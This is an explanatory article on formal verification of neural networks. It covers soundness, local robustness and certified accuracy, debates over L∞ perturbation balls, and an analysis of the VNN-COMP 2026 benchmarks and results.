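# Why neural network verification centres on adversarial robustness, and what changes when a whole safe region must be verified

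## What it means to verify a neural network

In computer science, verifying a neural network means proving mathematically that the trained network's output meets a given condition for every input in a given set. A network learns its behaviour from a finite number of examples, and nobody writes down what it should do on all other inputs. Engineers therefore want such proofs for the networks they use, or hope to use, in aircraft, cars and medical software.

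For ordinary software, the classic aim of verification is functional correctness, which means that the program computes exactly the mathematical function it is supposed to compute. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, considers this aim unrealistic for deep learning because people use neural networks for tasks that no one can define mathematically, such as recognising a cat. One can still try to prove partial properties, for example that a network still classifies a slightly brighter photograph of a dog as a dog, or that a robot with an obstacle on its right does not turn right. A successful proof establishes only that one property and does not show that the network performs its task well.

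### A network as a function

To a verifier, a neural network is a function f that takes a list of numbers and returns another list of numbers. The inputs might be the brightness values of pixels, or the distance and speed of an aircraft. The function works in layers. Each layer multiplies the values it receives by fixed weights, adds fixed constants called biases, and then usually applies a simple non-linear function to every result. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

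ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

The ReLU function leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If v is the list of values in one layer, the values in the next are ReLU(Wv + b), where W holds the weights and b the biases. In a classifier, the final layer gives one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

A network small enough to work through by hand has one input x, two hidden units and one output y:

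- h₁ = ReLU(x)
- h₂ = ReLU(−x)
- y = h₁ + h₂

For x = 3 the hidden units hold 3 and 0, so y = 3. For x = −2 they hold 0 and 2, so y = 2. The network computes the absolute value of x. Each ReLU is either on or off, and once we know which ones are on, the network reduces to a linear formula, which is y = x when x is positive and y = −x when x is negative. Large ReLU networks have the same structure with far more pieces, since n units have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns.

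### The query and its negation

A verification query consists of a network f, a set X of allowed inputs and a condition ψ on the output. The question is whether

for all x in X, ψ(f(x)) holds.

The set X and the condition ψ together form the specification. Verifiers usually look for a counterexample, an x in X for which ψ(f(x)) fails, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) sets out. Determining whether a counterexample exists is equivalent to determining whether the specification holds, because a statement about all inputs is true exactly when no input breaks it.

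The names of the verdicts come from this second form and are easy for newcomers to read backwards. "Unsat" (unsatisfiable) means that no counterexample exists, so the property is proved. "Sat" means that a counterexample exists, so the property is false. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) formally defines this reading for VNN-LIB, the field's standard file format for specifications: a file represents the question of whether some input satisfies everything in it. Whoever writes a specification must therefore describe the failure to be ruled out. For a classifier that should answer "dog", the file describes an input in X on which some other class scores at least as high as "dog". *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) lists having to negate the property by hand among the format's drawbacks.

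In the small network above, let X be all numbers from −1 to 1 and take the claim y ≤ 1.5. No x in that range has an absolute value above 1.5, so the verdict is unsat. The claim y ≤ 0.9 fails at x = 0.95, so the verdict is sat. Anyone can confirm the sat verdict by running the network on 0.95. The unsat verdict has no such quick check, which is why it matters so much that the verifier is trustworthy.

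The developers of these tools have compared them every year since 2020 at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Each test problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

### Why testing is not enough

Suppose a tester checks the false claim y ≤ 0.9 at the input values −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 0.8, and it holds at all four. With only one input variable, a finer grid would soon expose the error. With thousands of variables, a grid would have too many points to test, and even a fine grid leaves untested values between its points.

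The field's standard example of this problem is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its prototype used 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs, five inputs describing the aircraft and an intruder, and five outputs scoring the possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score. Earlier certification work included 1.5 million simulated encounters. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) judged that work insufficient to prove the absence of faults in a network whose inputs vary continuously, and used their verifier, also called Reluplex, to check ten properties.

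One of these concerned a network for large vertical separation after a "weak left" advisory. Within a given range of positions and speeds, the network should either repeat "weak left" or give "clear of conflict". Reluplex found an input on which the network did neither, but simulations had already found the same discrepancy. Reluplex's distinctive contribution was its unsat verdicts, which no number of simulations could have supplied.

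Searching hard for errors is still a form of testing. Many verifiers begin with an adversarial attack, which searches step by step in the direction that brings the output closer to failure. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) trained 26 networks to defeat such searches and planted 206 counterexamples in them. The attacks find no counterexample, even though the property is false. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 contest, bases its verdicts on sampling and optimisation, and its developer describes the resulting unsat answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

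### Soundness and completeness

A sound verifier never reports a false property as proved, so if it returns unsat, no counterexample exists. A complete verifier always reaches a verdict, given enough time. Many fast methods are sound but incomplete, and can also return "unknown".

The absolute-value network shows how an "unknown" result arises. The claim that y ≤ 1.5 for x between −1 and 1 is true, but a quick method may fail to prove it. Such a method bounds h₁ and h₂ separately, each between 0 and 1, and so bounds their sum, y, between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because it ignores the fact that h₁ and h₂ cannot both be 1. Splitting the range of x at zero proves the claim on both halves. For x ≥ 0, h₂ is 0 and y is at most 1; for x ≤ 0, h₁ is 0 and y is again at most 1.

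Complete verifiers keep splitting until every case is settled, and the number of cases can double with each ReLU. Katz and colleagues proved that the verification problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known method solves every instance in polynomial time. They also proved that the Reluplex procedure is sound and complete, but it timed out on the property that one ACAS Xu network never advises a strong turn when vertical separation is large. That query covered every direction and all distances up to 60,760 feet. Networks with more than a few million neurons also remain a challenge, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025).

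Bugs can also make a verifier unsound, even when its method is sound on paper. Zhou and colleagues used planted counterexamples to find bugs in three well-established verifiers. They also describe a case from the 2023 contest in which a fault in how one tool used an external solver led it to report every query in an image benchmark as proved.

Another gap arises because many verifiers treat networks as functions of exact real numbers, whereas a deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which the computer rounds. A property can therefore hold for the ideal network and narrowly fail for the deployed one. Roy and colleagues allow real-number reasoning in the new version of VNN-LIB, but only if the author of a specification explicitly permits it and thereby accepts that the result may be unsound.

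### What the input set contains

Everything so far holds for any choice of X, but the value of a proof depends heavily on that choice. In the VNN-COMP report by Ladner and colleagues, the proposers of the control benchmark cersyve distinguish three choices: a small set around a data sample, a part of the state space, and the entire state space.

The first case is typical of image classifiers. X contains every image whose pixel values all lie within a distance ε of those in a photograph that the network classifies correctly. A contest benchmark built on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, has 3,072 input numbers and sets ε to 1/255, a single step on the usual 256-level brightness scale. The output condition is that the predicted class stays the same, a property called local robustness. A proof covers only one photograph and its near-copies, so each new photograph needs a new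 query.

The second kind of set is an operating region, which someone chooses for its meaning in the application. The third ACAS Xu property describes an intruder straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft:

- distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet
- bearing of the intruder within 0.06 radians of dead ahead
- intruder's heading at least 3.10 radians from the aircraft's own, so almost exactly opposite
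- own speed at least 980 feet per second, intruder's speed at least 960

For every such encounter, the network must not give "clear of conflict" as its top advisory. This region is not centred on a recorded encounter, and it is narrow in at least one dimension. Its 300-foot window is about half a percent of the 60,760 feet in the strong-turn query, while a change of 1/255 either way spans about 0.8 percent of a pixel's scale. The difference between the aviation region and the pixel region is where their limits come from. An aviation engineer can explain why 1,500 feet matters and can argue for another figure.

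In the third case, X is the whole state space or a safe set within it. The network is now part of a moving system, and the state describes that system at one moment. For a cart approaching a wall, the state could be its distance from the wall and its speed. A cart moving at high speed one metre from the wall has not crashed, but it cannot brake in time, so a safe set must exclude that state. Every state in a safe set must satisfy the safety constraint, and the next state must also be in the set, a property known as forward invariance. Checking only the neighbourhoods of a few recorded journeys is not enough, because the system could leave the set from a single unchecked state.

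The cersyve benchmark has nine control tasks with two to six state variables each. Its input set is a box containing every state in a bounded space, and its output conditions are constraint satisfaction and forward invariance. The network under test has to include the system's equations of motion and its controller so that the problem can be posed as a standard query.

### Properties that need two inputs

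Some rules cannot be broken by a single input. Albarghouthi gives the example of a website that predicts house prices, where more floor area should not lower the predicted price. A counterexample is a pair of houses that differ only in floor area, where the larger one has the lower predicted price, so the query must range over pairs of inputs. Cordeiro and colleagues use the term hyper-properties for requirements that apply to any input, however far from the data. Their classic example is global robustness, which requires any two inputs that are close together, anywhere in the domain, to give close outputs.

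Local robustness also compares two inputs, but one is a known data point with a known class, so only the other varies. Global robustness lets both vary. Katz and colleagues expressed it by placing two copies of the network side by side. This doubled the number of ReLUs, with no small input region to limit the search, and they succeeded only on small networks. For years the standard file format, VNN-LIB, allowed only one network with one input, so users had to merge the copies into a single model beforehand. Version 2.0 lets users declare the same network twice and mark the copies as equal, so that a verifier can reuse one copy's bounds for the other.

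## Local robustness and what a certificate of it says

### The definition

In a local robustness query, let x₀ be the given image, made of n numbers between 0 and 1, and let y be its class. The allowed inputs are

B(x₀, ε) = { x : |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every i from 1 to n }

The L∞ ("L-infinity") distance between two images is the largest change to any single number, so mathematicians call this set the L∞ ball of radius ε around x₀. It is a box with sides of length 2ε. It includes images in which every number has shifted by ε, in any combination of directions, but not an image in which one number has shifted by more than ε, even if the rest are unchanged.

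The output condition compares scores. If f(x)[j] is the score of class j, then the margin of y over j is f(x)[y] − f(x)[j], and the network is locally robust at x₀ when

f(x)[y] − f(x)[j] > 0 for every x in B(x₀, ε) and every class j other than y.

To prove local robustness, a verifier needs a lower bound on the smallest margin in the box. Suppose a network gives a photograph 4.0 for "dog" and 3.1 for "cat", a margin of 0.9. If the verifier can show that this margin stays at or above 0.2 for every image in the box, and that the margins over the other classes stay larger, it has proved local robustness. A lower bound of −0.3 would leave the result "unknown".

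Published definitions of local robustness differ on whether the network's answer must be correct. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) requires the network to give the correct class throughout the ball. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) requires only that the class throughout the ball match the one the network gives at the centre, x₀. The two definitions agree whenever the network classifies x₀ correctly. If it misclassifies x₀, it can still satisfy the weaker definition, so a verifier can certify a wrong answer.

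Both versions rely on somebody having labelled x₀ "dog" and on the assumption that no change within ε turns a dog into something else, so neither needs a description of a dog. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) calls this use of the ball "label propagation", since it extends a known label to the points nearby. It gets round the lack of a mathematical definition of the task, which *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls a chicken-and-egg problem. The assumption is safe at 2/255, where the changes are barely visible, but it limits how large ε can be. At ε = 0.5 the ball around every image contains the same uniform grey image, which no network can assign to two different classes.

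### Certified accuracy

To score a network, researchers run the query on every image in a test set, a collection kept apart from the training data. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that the verifier proves locally robust at a given ε. Standard accuracy is the share that the network classifies correctly without perturbation, so it can never be lower than certified accuracy.

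The Challenging Certified Training benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026 supplies current figures. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University built it from six image classifiers. Before choosing the contest queries, he ran α,β-CROWN, the verifier that went on to win the contest, on 10,000 test images per network with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues give the results (TinyImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes):

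| Images and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

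Across the six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 queries reached the 1,000-second time limit without a verdict, using about 830 hours of computing in total.

Certified accuracy counts an unresolved query as a failure, so it is a lower bound on the share of images where the network is robust. For the first network in the table, the true share lies between 66.04 percent and 72.62 percent, where the upper figure assumes that every unresolved query is provable. For the wider version of that network, it lies between 60.28 and 74.61 percent. The narrower network has the higher certified accuracy, but the wider one may be more robust, because certified accuracy also depends on how easy a network is to verify. At 8/255, the time limit matters much less, and the verifier found counterexamples for at least a fifth of all test images that the CNN-7 network had classified correctly.

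The contest used only 60 of these queries, which Kaulen chose for difficulty. For each network, he took two that α,β-CROWN had settled within 10 seconds, two it had settled in 10 to 100 seconds, three in 100 to 1,000 seconds, and three it had left unresolved. In the contest, the same tool settled 38 of the 60, with 27 proofs and 11 counterexamples. These numbers are useful for comparing verifiers on hard queries, but they don't measure certified accuracy.

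All six networks come from certified training, which rewards a network during training for being provable. The method here, MTL-IBP, minimises a weighted sum of two penalties:

α · L_ver + (1 − α) · L_adv

L_adv is the network's error on the worst image an attack finds inside the ball. L_ver is an upper limit on its error over the whole ball, computed with interval bound propagation (IBP). IBP is quick, but it bounds each neuron separately, which made it too loose for the absolute-value network. A larger α generally makes the finished network easier to certify but less accurate on ordinary images. Kaulen and colleagues note that certified training in general produces networks that do far worse on unperturbed data than conventionally trained ones.

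Their study also shows where progress has stalled. They tuned four training methods with the same number of trials each and compared the full range of trade-offs between standard and certified accuracy that each could reach. At 2/255 the newer methods are clearly ahead. At 8/255 plain IBP, the oldest of the four, reached 35.35 percent certified accuracy with 50.98 percent standard accuracy, while one MTL-IBP network reached 35.27 percent with 54.18 percent. Years of work have raised standard accuracy at 8/255 by about three points, with almost no change in certified accuracy.

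### Volume against probability

An obvious objection to such scores is that the certified balls cover almost none of the input space. The arithmetic is easy to do. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so the space of all possible images is a cube with 3,072 dimensions and sides of length 1. A ball of radius 8/255 is a box with sides of 16/255, or about 0.063. Its volume is

(16/255)³⁰⁷² ≈ 10⁻³⁶⁹⁴

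and 10,000 such balls together fill at most about 10⁻³⁶⁹⁰ of the cube. The true figure is smaller still, because the network is not robust in most of the balls and because many of them stick out over the edge of the cube.

The number is less damaging than it sounds, because nearly every set has a tiny volume in so many dimensions. Even a box that spans 90 percent of the range of every pixel value fills less than 10⁻¹⁴⁰ of the cube. Nearly all of the cube consists of images that look like television static, which nobody will ask a classifier to label. Users care about how often the images that arrive fall in places where the network is provably robust.

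Certified accuracy estimates exactly this, on certain conditions. Let p be the chance that the network correctly classifies a fresh image from the same source as the test set and that the verifier certifies it within the same time limit. Each test image is one trial, which succeeds or fails. If the trials are independent and nobody used the test images in building the network, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far the observed share p̂ can stray from p after n trials:

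P( |p̂ − p| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nt²)

With n = 10,000, the right-hand side equals 0.05 when t is √(ln 40 / 20,000), or about 0.0136. So at 95 percent confidence, p is within about 1.4 percentage points of the score. That puts it between 64.7 and 67.4 percent for the CNN-7 network at 2/255, and between 34.1 and 36.8 percent for the one at 8/255. The formula does not include the number of pixels or the volume of the balls.

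Mangal and colleagues also read the score as an estimate of accuracy on unseen data in the presence of an adversary. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, are more cautious. They write that designers would like to know about all the "relevant" balls, but that this set has no formal characterisation, so the balls around test images stand in for it. They see no guarantee that the network is robust in any unseen ball, and value the exercise mainly as a way to compare networks. The two readings are compatible because Hoeffding's inequality gives a rate over many fresh images but doesn't determine whether the next one will be a success.

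### What the probability leaves out

The calculation requires that the test images played no part in building the network, but Kaulen and colleagues report that researchers in certified training commonly tune their settings on the test set. They call the practice "clearly problematic", though they followed it in their main experiments to keep their results comparable with earlier ones. If someone fixed 300 networks in advance and kept the one with the best test score, the margin would have to widen from 1.4 to 2.2 points to hold for all 300 at once. Tuning programs, however, choose each new setting based on earlier scores, so even the wider margin is not guaranteed to hold.

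To measure the effect, the team repeated the tuning on CIFAR-10, this time using a fifth of the training images, which they had held back. At 2/255 the trade-offs were worse for every method, and they conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance. Part of the gap may arise because holding back images can leave fewer to train on. Kaulen does not state in the contest report how he tuned the six benchmark networks, so the intervals above hold for them only if he did not use the test images for tuning.

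The fresh images must also come from the same source. A score on CIFAR-10 gives no statistical guarantee for images taken with a different camera or in fog.

The guarantee covers the worst case within each ball, but the score is an average across balls. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues described robustness scores in general as "an expectation over the data distribution, not a worst case guarantee". Their example is the "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and waits for an image that the network already gets wrong. Against the CNN-7 network at 2/255, this succeeds on about one image in six. Any training method that lowers standard accuracy to gain robustness makes the attack easier. An attacker who can choose the starting image does even better, because a rate of 66 percent leaves a third of the images to choose from.

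A user can run the verifier on a new image when it arrives, but nobody has labelled that image yet. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position* that the certificate then gives only a minimum distance to the nearest change of class, and that the class itself may be wrong. Their example is a classifier that returns the same class for every input. It is robust at every input and every ε, but its certified accuracy is 10 percent on a test set with ten equally common classes.

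An image that an attacker has already altered can also receive a certificate. If the attacker moved the image by at most ε, the original lies within ε of the altered image, so a certificate of radius ε around the altered image shows that the network would have given the original the same class. The attacker therefore did not change the network's answer, though that answer may still be wrong. Mangal and colleagues describe systems that run this check on each input and decline to answer when it fails.

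### Data points as specifications

Another criticism is that balls around known images are too narrow a specification. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) call the usual practice "data as specification" and describe the result as overfitted. They tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by measuring the L∞ distance between every two images of the same digit. For each digit, even the closest pair was much further apart than 0.05, the largest ε in the 2021 contest. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen compared each MNIST test image with its nearest neighbour and found no pair closer than 0.33. Proofs of robustness around every training image can therefore fail to cover a single test image, and Geng and colleagues put the coverage at 0 percent. They propose specifying a class by which neurons are active, and one such specification covered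 84 percent of the test images of the digit 1.

The 0 percent and the 66.04 percent measure different things. Geng and colleagues ask whether existing proofs apply to a new image, and they do not. Certified accuracy measures how often a new proof, made for the new image, would succeed. Critics are right that no number of local proofs defines the digit 1, and a new query on one of the benchmark networks can take more than a quarter of an hour, but this does not show that the score is meaningless. In their 2024 paper, Geng and colleagues call the practice "simple but extremely overfitted" as a way of learning specifications, but accept that local neighbourhoods are a fair testbed for comparing networks' robustness.

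The same paper has an example in which coverage is a sensible measure. In a head-on encounter, the ACAS Xu inputs for which the right advisory is "weak left" form an irregular region that can be drawn on a page. Balls around three reference points covered 4.23 percent of it. Every point in the uncovered part is an encounter that two aircraft could have, so an engineer would want a verdict on all of them. The volume objection fails for photographs because most of the pixel cube is meaningless noise, but it applies wherever the whole input region is meaningful.

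### Whether attackers stay inside the ball

All of this assumes that the ball contains the changes that matter. Gilmer and colleagues disputed that in 2018, when researchers commonly presented defences against small perturbations as contributions to security. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to keep their changes imperceptible, and found no convincing case. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing matches crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers do not mind. Spammers compose their images from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to. Researchers' favourite example was a stop sign subtly altered to fool a self-driving car, but a vandal can knock the sign over or put a bag on it, and the car has to handle missing signs anyway.

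They also objected to the ball as a model of what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to see, yet for most images it is a large change in L∞ distance, because the pixels along edges change value sharply. They then tested the best defence available for MNIST at the time, a network that others had trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. They left the strokes of each digit alone and altered the background freely. A person could still read the digits, but the network's accuracy fell to zero. In another test they drew a random line across the image, and typically needed about six tries to produce an error.

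Mangal and colleagues answered this criticism in 2023. They concede that the ball is too small in one way, since real attackers need not stay inside it, and too generous in another, since few attackers control every pixel. They defend it as a minimal requirement for security-critical uses. They argue that nobody can formally define when two images mean the same thing, so every richer threat model depends on a judgement that the ball does not require. If an attacker can make small changes among others, a network that fails against small changes also fails against that attacker. Passing is much weaker evidence of security, as the MNIST experiment shows.

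The disagreement continues. Cullen and colleagues (2025) point out that rotations and shifts usually fall outside the certified sets, and they worry that companies will drop their other precautions because of the word "guarantee". They add that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where not to search. In research on training, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still used only L∞ balls, and they caution that their findings may not carry over to other kinds of perturbation.

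Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the 2018 paper who dissented from parts of it, suggested a way to make the choice concrete, which is to ask how often an attacker would have to be present for the robust network to be the better one. Suppose an ordinary network classifies 95 percent of images correctly and none under attack. The CNN-7 network at 2/255 manages 83.54 percent without an attack and at least 66.04 percent with one. If a share q of the inputs comes from attackers, the two networks break even when

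95(1 − q) = 83.54(1 − q) + 66.04q

which gives a q of about 15 percent. Few image classifiers face an attacker that often, though a filter for banned content might. The sum also assumes that every attacker keeps to changes of 2/255. If they crop the picture instead, the 66.04 percent no longer applies, and the buyer has still given up more than 11 points of accuracy on everyone else's images.

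## What the VNN-COMP benchmarks ask for

VNN-COMP's organisers publish every network, specification and result, so anyone can use the competition to measure how far local robustness dominates the field. In 2026, 13 tools competed on 30 benchmarks containing 3,618 queries in total.

### Points, time limits and tracks

In VNN-COMP, an instance is one query with a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances, such as one image classifier with 100 test images. Under the scoring rules that Ladner and colleagues set out, a tool earns 10 points for a correct verdict, whether a proof or a counterexample, and none if it runs out of time or answers "unknown". It loses 150 points for an incorrect verdict. It gets no extra points for finishing early.

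The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, and add up the scores. Every benchmark therefore has the same weight, so the 12 queries of the control benchmark cersyve count as much as the 1,080 queries of safeNLP, a benchmark on classifying sentences.

The people who propose a benchmark also set its time limits, which should total no more than six hours. Two of the 2026 benchmarks exceeded this cap, with totals of 15 and 11.5 hours.

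The tool developers vote on which benchmarks matter most. If at least half of them vote for a benchmark, it goes into the regular track, which is used for the main ranking. The others go into an extended track, which is ranked separately. In 2026 the regular track had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 instances.

### Sorting the benchmarks by input set

The classification below sorts the benchmarks by the kind of input set they use. Ladner and colleagues do not sort them this way, so the classification is this reference's own, based on the proposers' descriptions and on the instance counts and time budgets in the contest report.

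| Input set | Regular benchmarks in 2026 (instances) | Instances | Share | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small pixel changes to one image; the class must stay right | CIFAR-100 (200), TinyImageNet (200), ViT (200), CORA (180), Challenging Certified Training (60), Traffic Signs (45), VGGNet16 (18) | 903 | 26.8% | 36.3 |
| Other small changes to a data point, or another output condition | safeNLP (1,080), MetaRoom (100), Dist Shift (72), YOLO (72), ml4acopf (69) | 1,393 | 41.3% | 35.3 |
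| A region with a meaning in the application | NN4Sys (194), ACAS Xu (186), LinearizeNN (60) | 440 | 13.0% | 27.0 |
| A safe set or stability region | LSNC-ReLU (80), cersyve (12) | 92 | 2.7% | 0.9 |
| Synthetic | SAT ReLU (100), SoundnessBench (60), TLL Verify Bench (32) | 192 | 5.7% | 10.6 |
| Mixed or undescribed | MalBeWare (150), ReluSplitter (120), Collins RUL (62), cGAN (21) | 353 | 10.5% | 22.2 |

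The first row is local robustness as defined in the previous section. The properties in the second row also start from a known data point, but they vary the input in a different space or put a different condition on the output.

SafeNLP starts from sentences in which someone asks whether they are talking to a robot, or asks for medical advice. Software rewords each sentence, and a language model turns every version into a list of numbers. The input set is the smallest box that contains all the versions, and the network must give every point in it the right class. MetaRoom moves the camera, by distances as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, instead of changing the pixels directly. Dist Shift uses a second network to slant a handwritten digit and varies that network's settings around a typical value.

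In YOLO, the network is an object detector and must still detect the object with at least one of its boxes. In ml4acopf, the network predicts how to run an electricity grid. Power demand varies around a known pattern, and the prediction must not violate the grid's physical limits by more than a set tolerance.

The regions in the third and fourth rows were chosen for their meaning. NN4Sys covers networks inside computer systems, such as one that predicts where a database has stored a record. For every input in a given interval, the prediction must fall within a matching interval, though some queries compare two inputs instead. LinearizeNN concerns a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Each region covers a range of distances from the centre line and a range of headings, within which the controller's output must stay close to a simple linear formula. LSNC-ReLU concerns the stability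 of a drone's controller, and cersyve concerns safe sets.

The networks and input regions in the synthetic benchmarks don't represent anything outside the contest. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built SAT ReLU by turning random logic puzzles with known answers into networks. The TLL benchmark uses randomly generated networks whose two inputs each range from −2 to 2.

The last row contains the benchmarks that do not fit the other rows. Collins RUL, which predicts how much life an aircraft part has left, has both local robustness queries and rules of the form "if the inputs are in these ranges, the prediction must be in that one". ReluSplitter takes queries from earlier contests, including ACAS Xu and image benchmarks, and makes them harder without changing the answer. The cGAN queries confine an image generator's inputs to small ranges, but the proposers do not tie those ranges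 to recorded data. MalBeWare classifies malware from about 4,000 input values, which suggests local robustness, but its proposers supplied no description.

### How dominant local perturbation is

The first two rows together hold 12 benchmarks and 2,296 instances, which is 68 percent of the instances but only half of the benchmarks, and therefore half of the points that decide the ranking. The difference comes mainly from safeNLP, which supplies almost a third of all instances. Without it, the share of instances falls to 53 percent, close to the 54 percent of the time budget that all 12 benchmarks take up.

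The local share also depends on the definition used. It is 27 percent if only pixel changes to an image classifier count, and 73 percent if MalBeWare is added to the 12 benchmarks. SafeNLP is the most debatable case. Its boxes surround a given sentence, but rewordings with the same meaning, rather than a fixed ε, determine their size. Counting SafeNLP under meaningful regions instead would raise their share from 16 percent to 48 percent and cut the local share to 36 percent.

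The output condition varies less than the input sets. Ten of the twelve local benchmarks, containing 64 percent of all regular instances, require the network to keep giving the right class. It is therefore safer to say that most contest queries concern the stability of a classification than that most concern pixels.

Safe sets and stability regions are rare under any definition. They account for 92 instances, fewer than 3 percent of the total, and less than 1 percent of the time budget. Each cersyve query gets about a minute and a half on average, and each LSNC-ReLU query about half a minute.

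The extended track has only 245 instances, so it changes these proportions little. Two of its benchmarks, with 100 instances between them, use the new file format to compare runs of ACAS Xu networks, and another concerns adaptive cruise control. Even if none of the 245 instances counted as local perturbation, the local share across both tracks would still be 63 percent.

As with Challenging Certified Training, proposers often choose difficult instances, so the contest's queries are not a random sample of those a user would pose. For CIFAR-100, which consists of small photographs in 100 classes, they dropped every image that a fast method could already verify. For ViT, which uses small versions of the transformer networks behind many current AI systems, they also dropped images for which an attack with 1,000 restarts found a counterexample. For ml4acopf, they adjusted the perturbation size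 until a simple attack failed.

### Earlier contests

The local share of instances was the same a year earlier. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 16 regular benchmarks, and its tables imply 2,699 instances. Under the same classification, 1,832 of these, or 68 percent, perturb a data point. However, only 6 of the 16 benchmarks, or 38 percent, were local.

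The share rose to half because the developers' votes added eight benchmarks to the regular track. Seven had been in the extended track in 2025, and one was new. Six of the eight perturb data points: the new Challenging Certified Training benchmark, ViT, VGGNet16, Traffic Signs, YOLO and ml4acopf. The other two are ReluSplitter and LSNC-ReLU, which is a stability benchmark.

In 2024 the contest had two tracks for the first time, with 12 regular and 8 extended benchmarks, according to *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* by Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024). At least 14 of those 20 were still in use under the same names in 2026. Eight of the 14 perturb data points, and three (ACAS Xu, NN4Sys and LinearizeNN) use meaningful regions.

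The surviving benchmarks from the years before that are consistent with a long-standing preference for images. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks, which perturb images, date from the 2022 contest, as does VGGNet16. ReluSplitter takes its queries from four older benchmarks, of which three concern images and one is ACAS Xu. The surviving benchmarks are not enough to estimate a percentage, since nobody has shown that they are typical of their years.

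### Who wins, and on which benchmarks

α,β-CROWN, developed mainly at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, won the 2026 regular track with 2,344.0 points out of a possible 2,400. It had also come first in 2024 and 2025. Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and they describe it as "vibe-coded". PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, was third with 1,813.6.

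The per-benchmark results can show whether the tools' ranking depends on the kind of input set. The next table gives average scores out of 100. A benchmark counts as zero if the tool solved nothing on it or did not take part.

| Tool | 12 local benchmarks | 5 region benchmarks | 7 others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 96.7 | 100.0 | 97.6 | 2,344.0 |
| Vibecheck | 90.4 | 99.0 | 99.8 | 2,278.6 |
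| PyRAT | 69.0 | 77.1 | 85.6 | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 66.3 | 72.2 | 81.3 | 1,725.5 |
| NNV | 40.0 | 52.8 | 58.0 | 1,149.5 |
| CORA | 30.5 | 58.1 | 57.0 | 1,055.5 |

The first four tools rank in the same order on the region benchmarks as they do overall, so good performance on images goes with good performance on regions, at least among the leaders. Only NNV and CORA change places. CORA's team, at the Technical University of Munich, also develops it for analysing controlled systems over time.

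The tools differed more on the two benchmarks about stability and safe sets than their averages show. On LSNC-ReLU, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each settled all 80 instances, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. No other tool proved any instance, though NNV and PyRAT found some of the counterexamples. On cersyve, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT each settled all 12 instances, with six proofs and six counterexamples. PyRAT and CORA each missed one proof, and five other tools produced none. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that Konstantin Kaulen entered as a baseline, settled 46 percent of all regular instances. It found all six counterexamples in cersyve but proved nothing there or in LSNC-ReLU.

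These results were better than in 2025. In that year only α,β-CROWN settled all of cersyve, and no other tool settled anything in LSNC-ReLU.

α,β-CROWN, the winner, settled all 532 instances on the five region benchmarks but only 91 percent of the local ones, even though the local regions are smaller. Of the 209 regular instances it failed to settle correctly, 207 perturb a data point. The number of inputs is a likely reason. All but one of those 207 instances come from image benchmarks, whose networks have hundreds or thousands of inputs. The networks in the region benchmarks have at most six inputs, except in NN4Sys, where they have up to 308. Some of the region networks are still large, with up to 37 million parameters in NN4Sys. The contest shows that tools can verify whole regions for networks with few inputs, but none of the five region benchmarks has a network with thousands of inputs.

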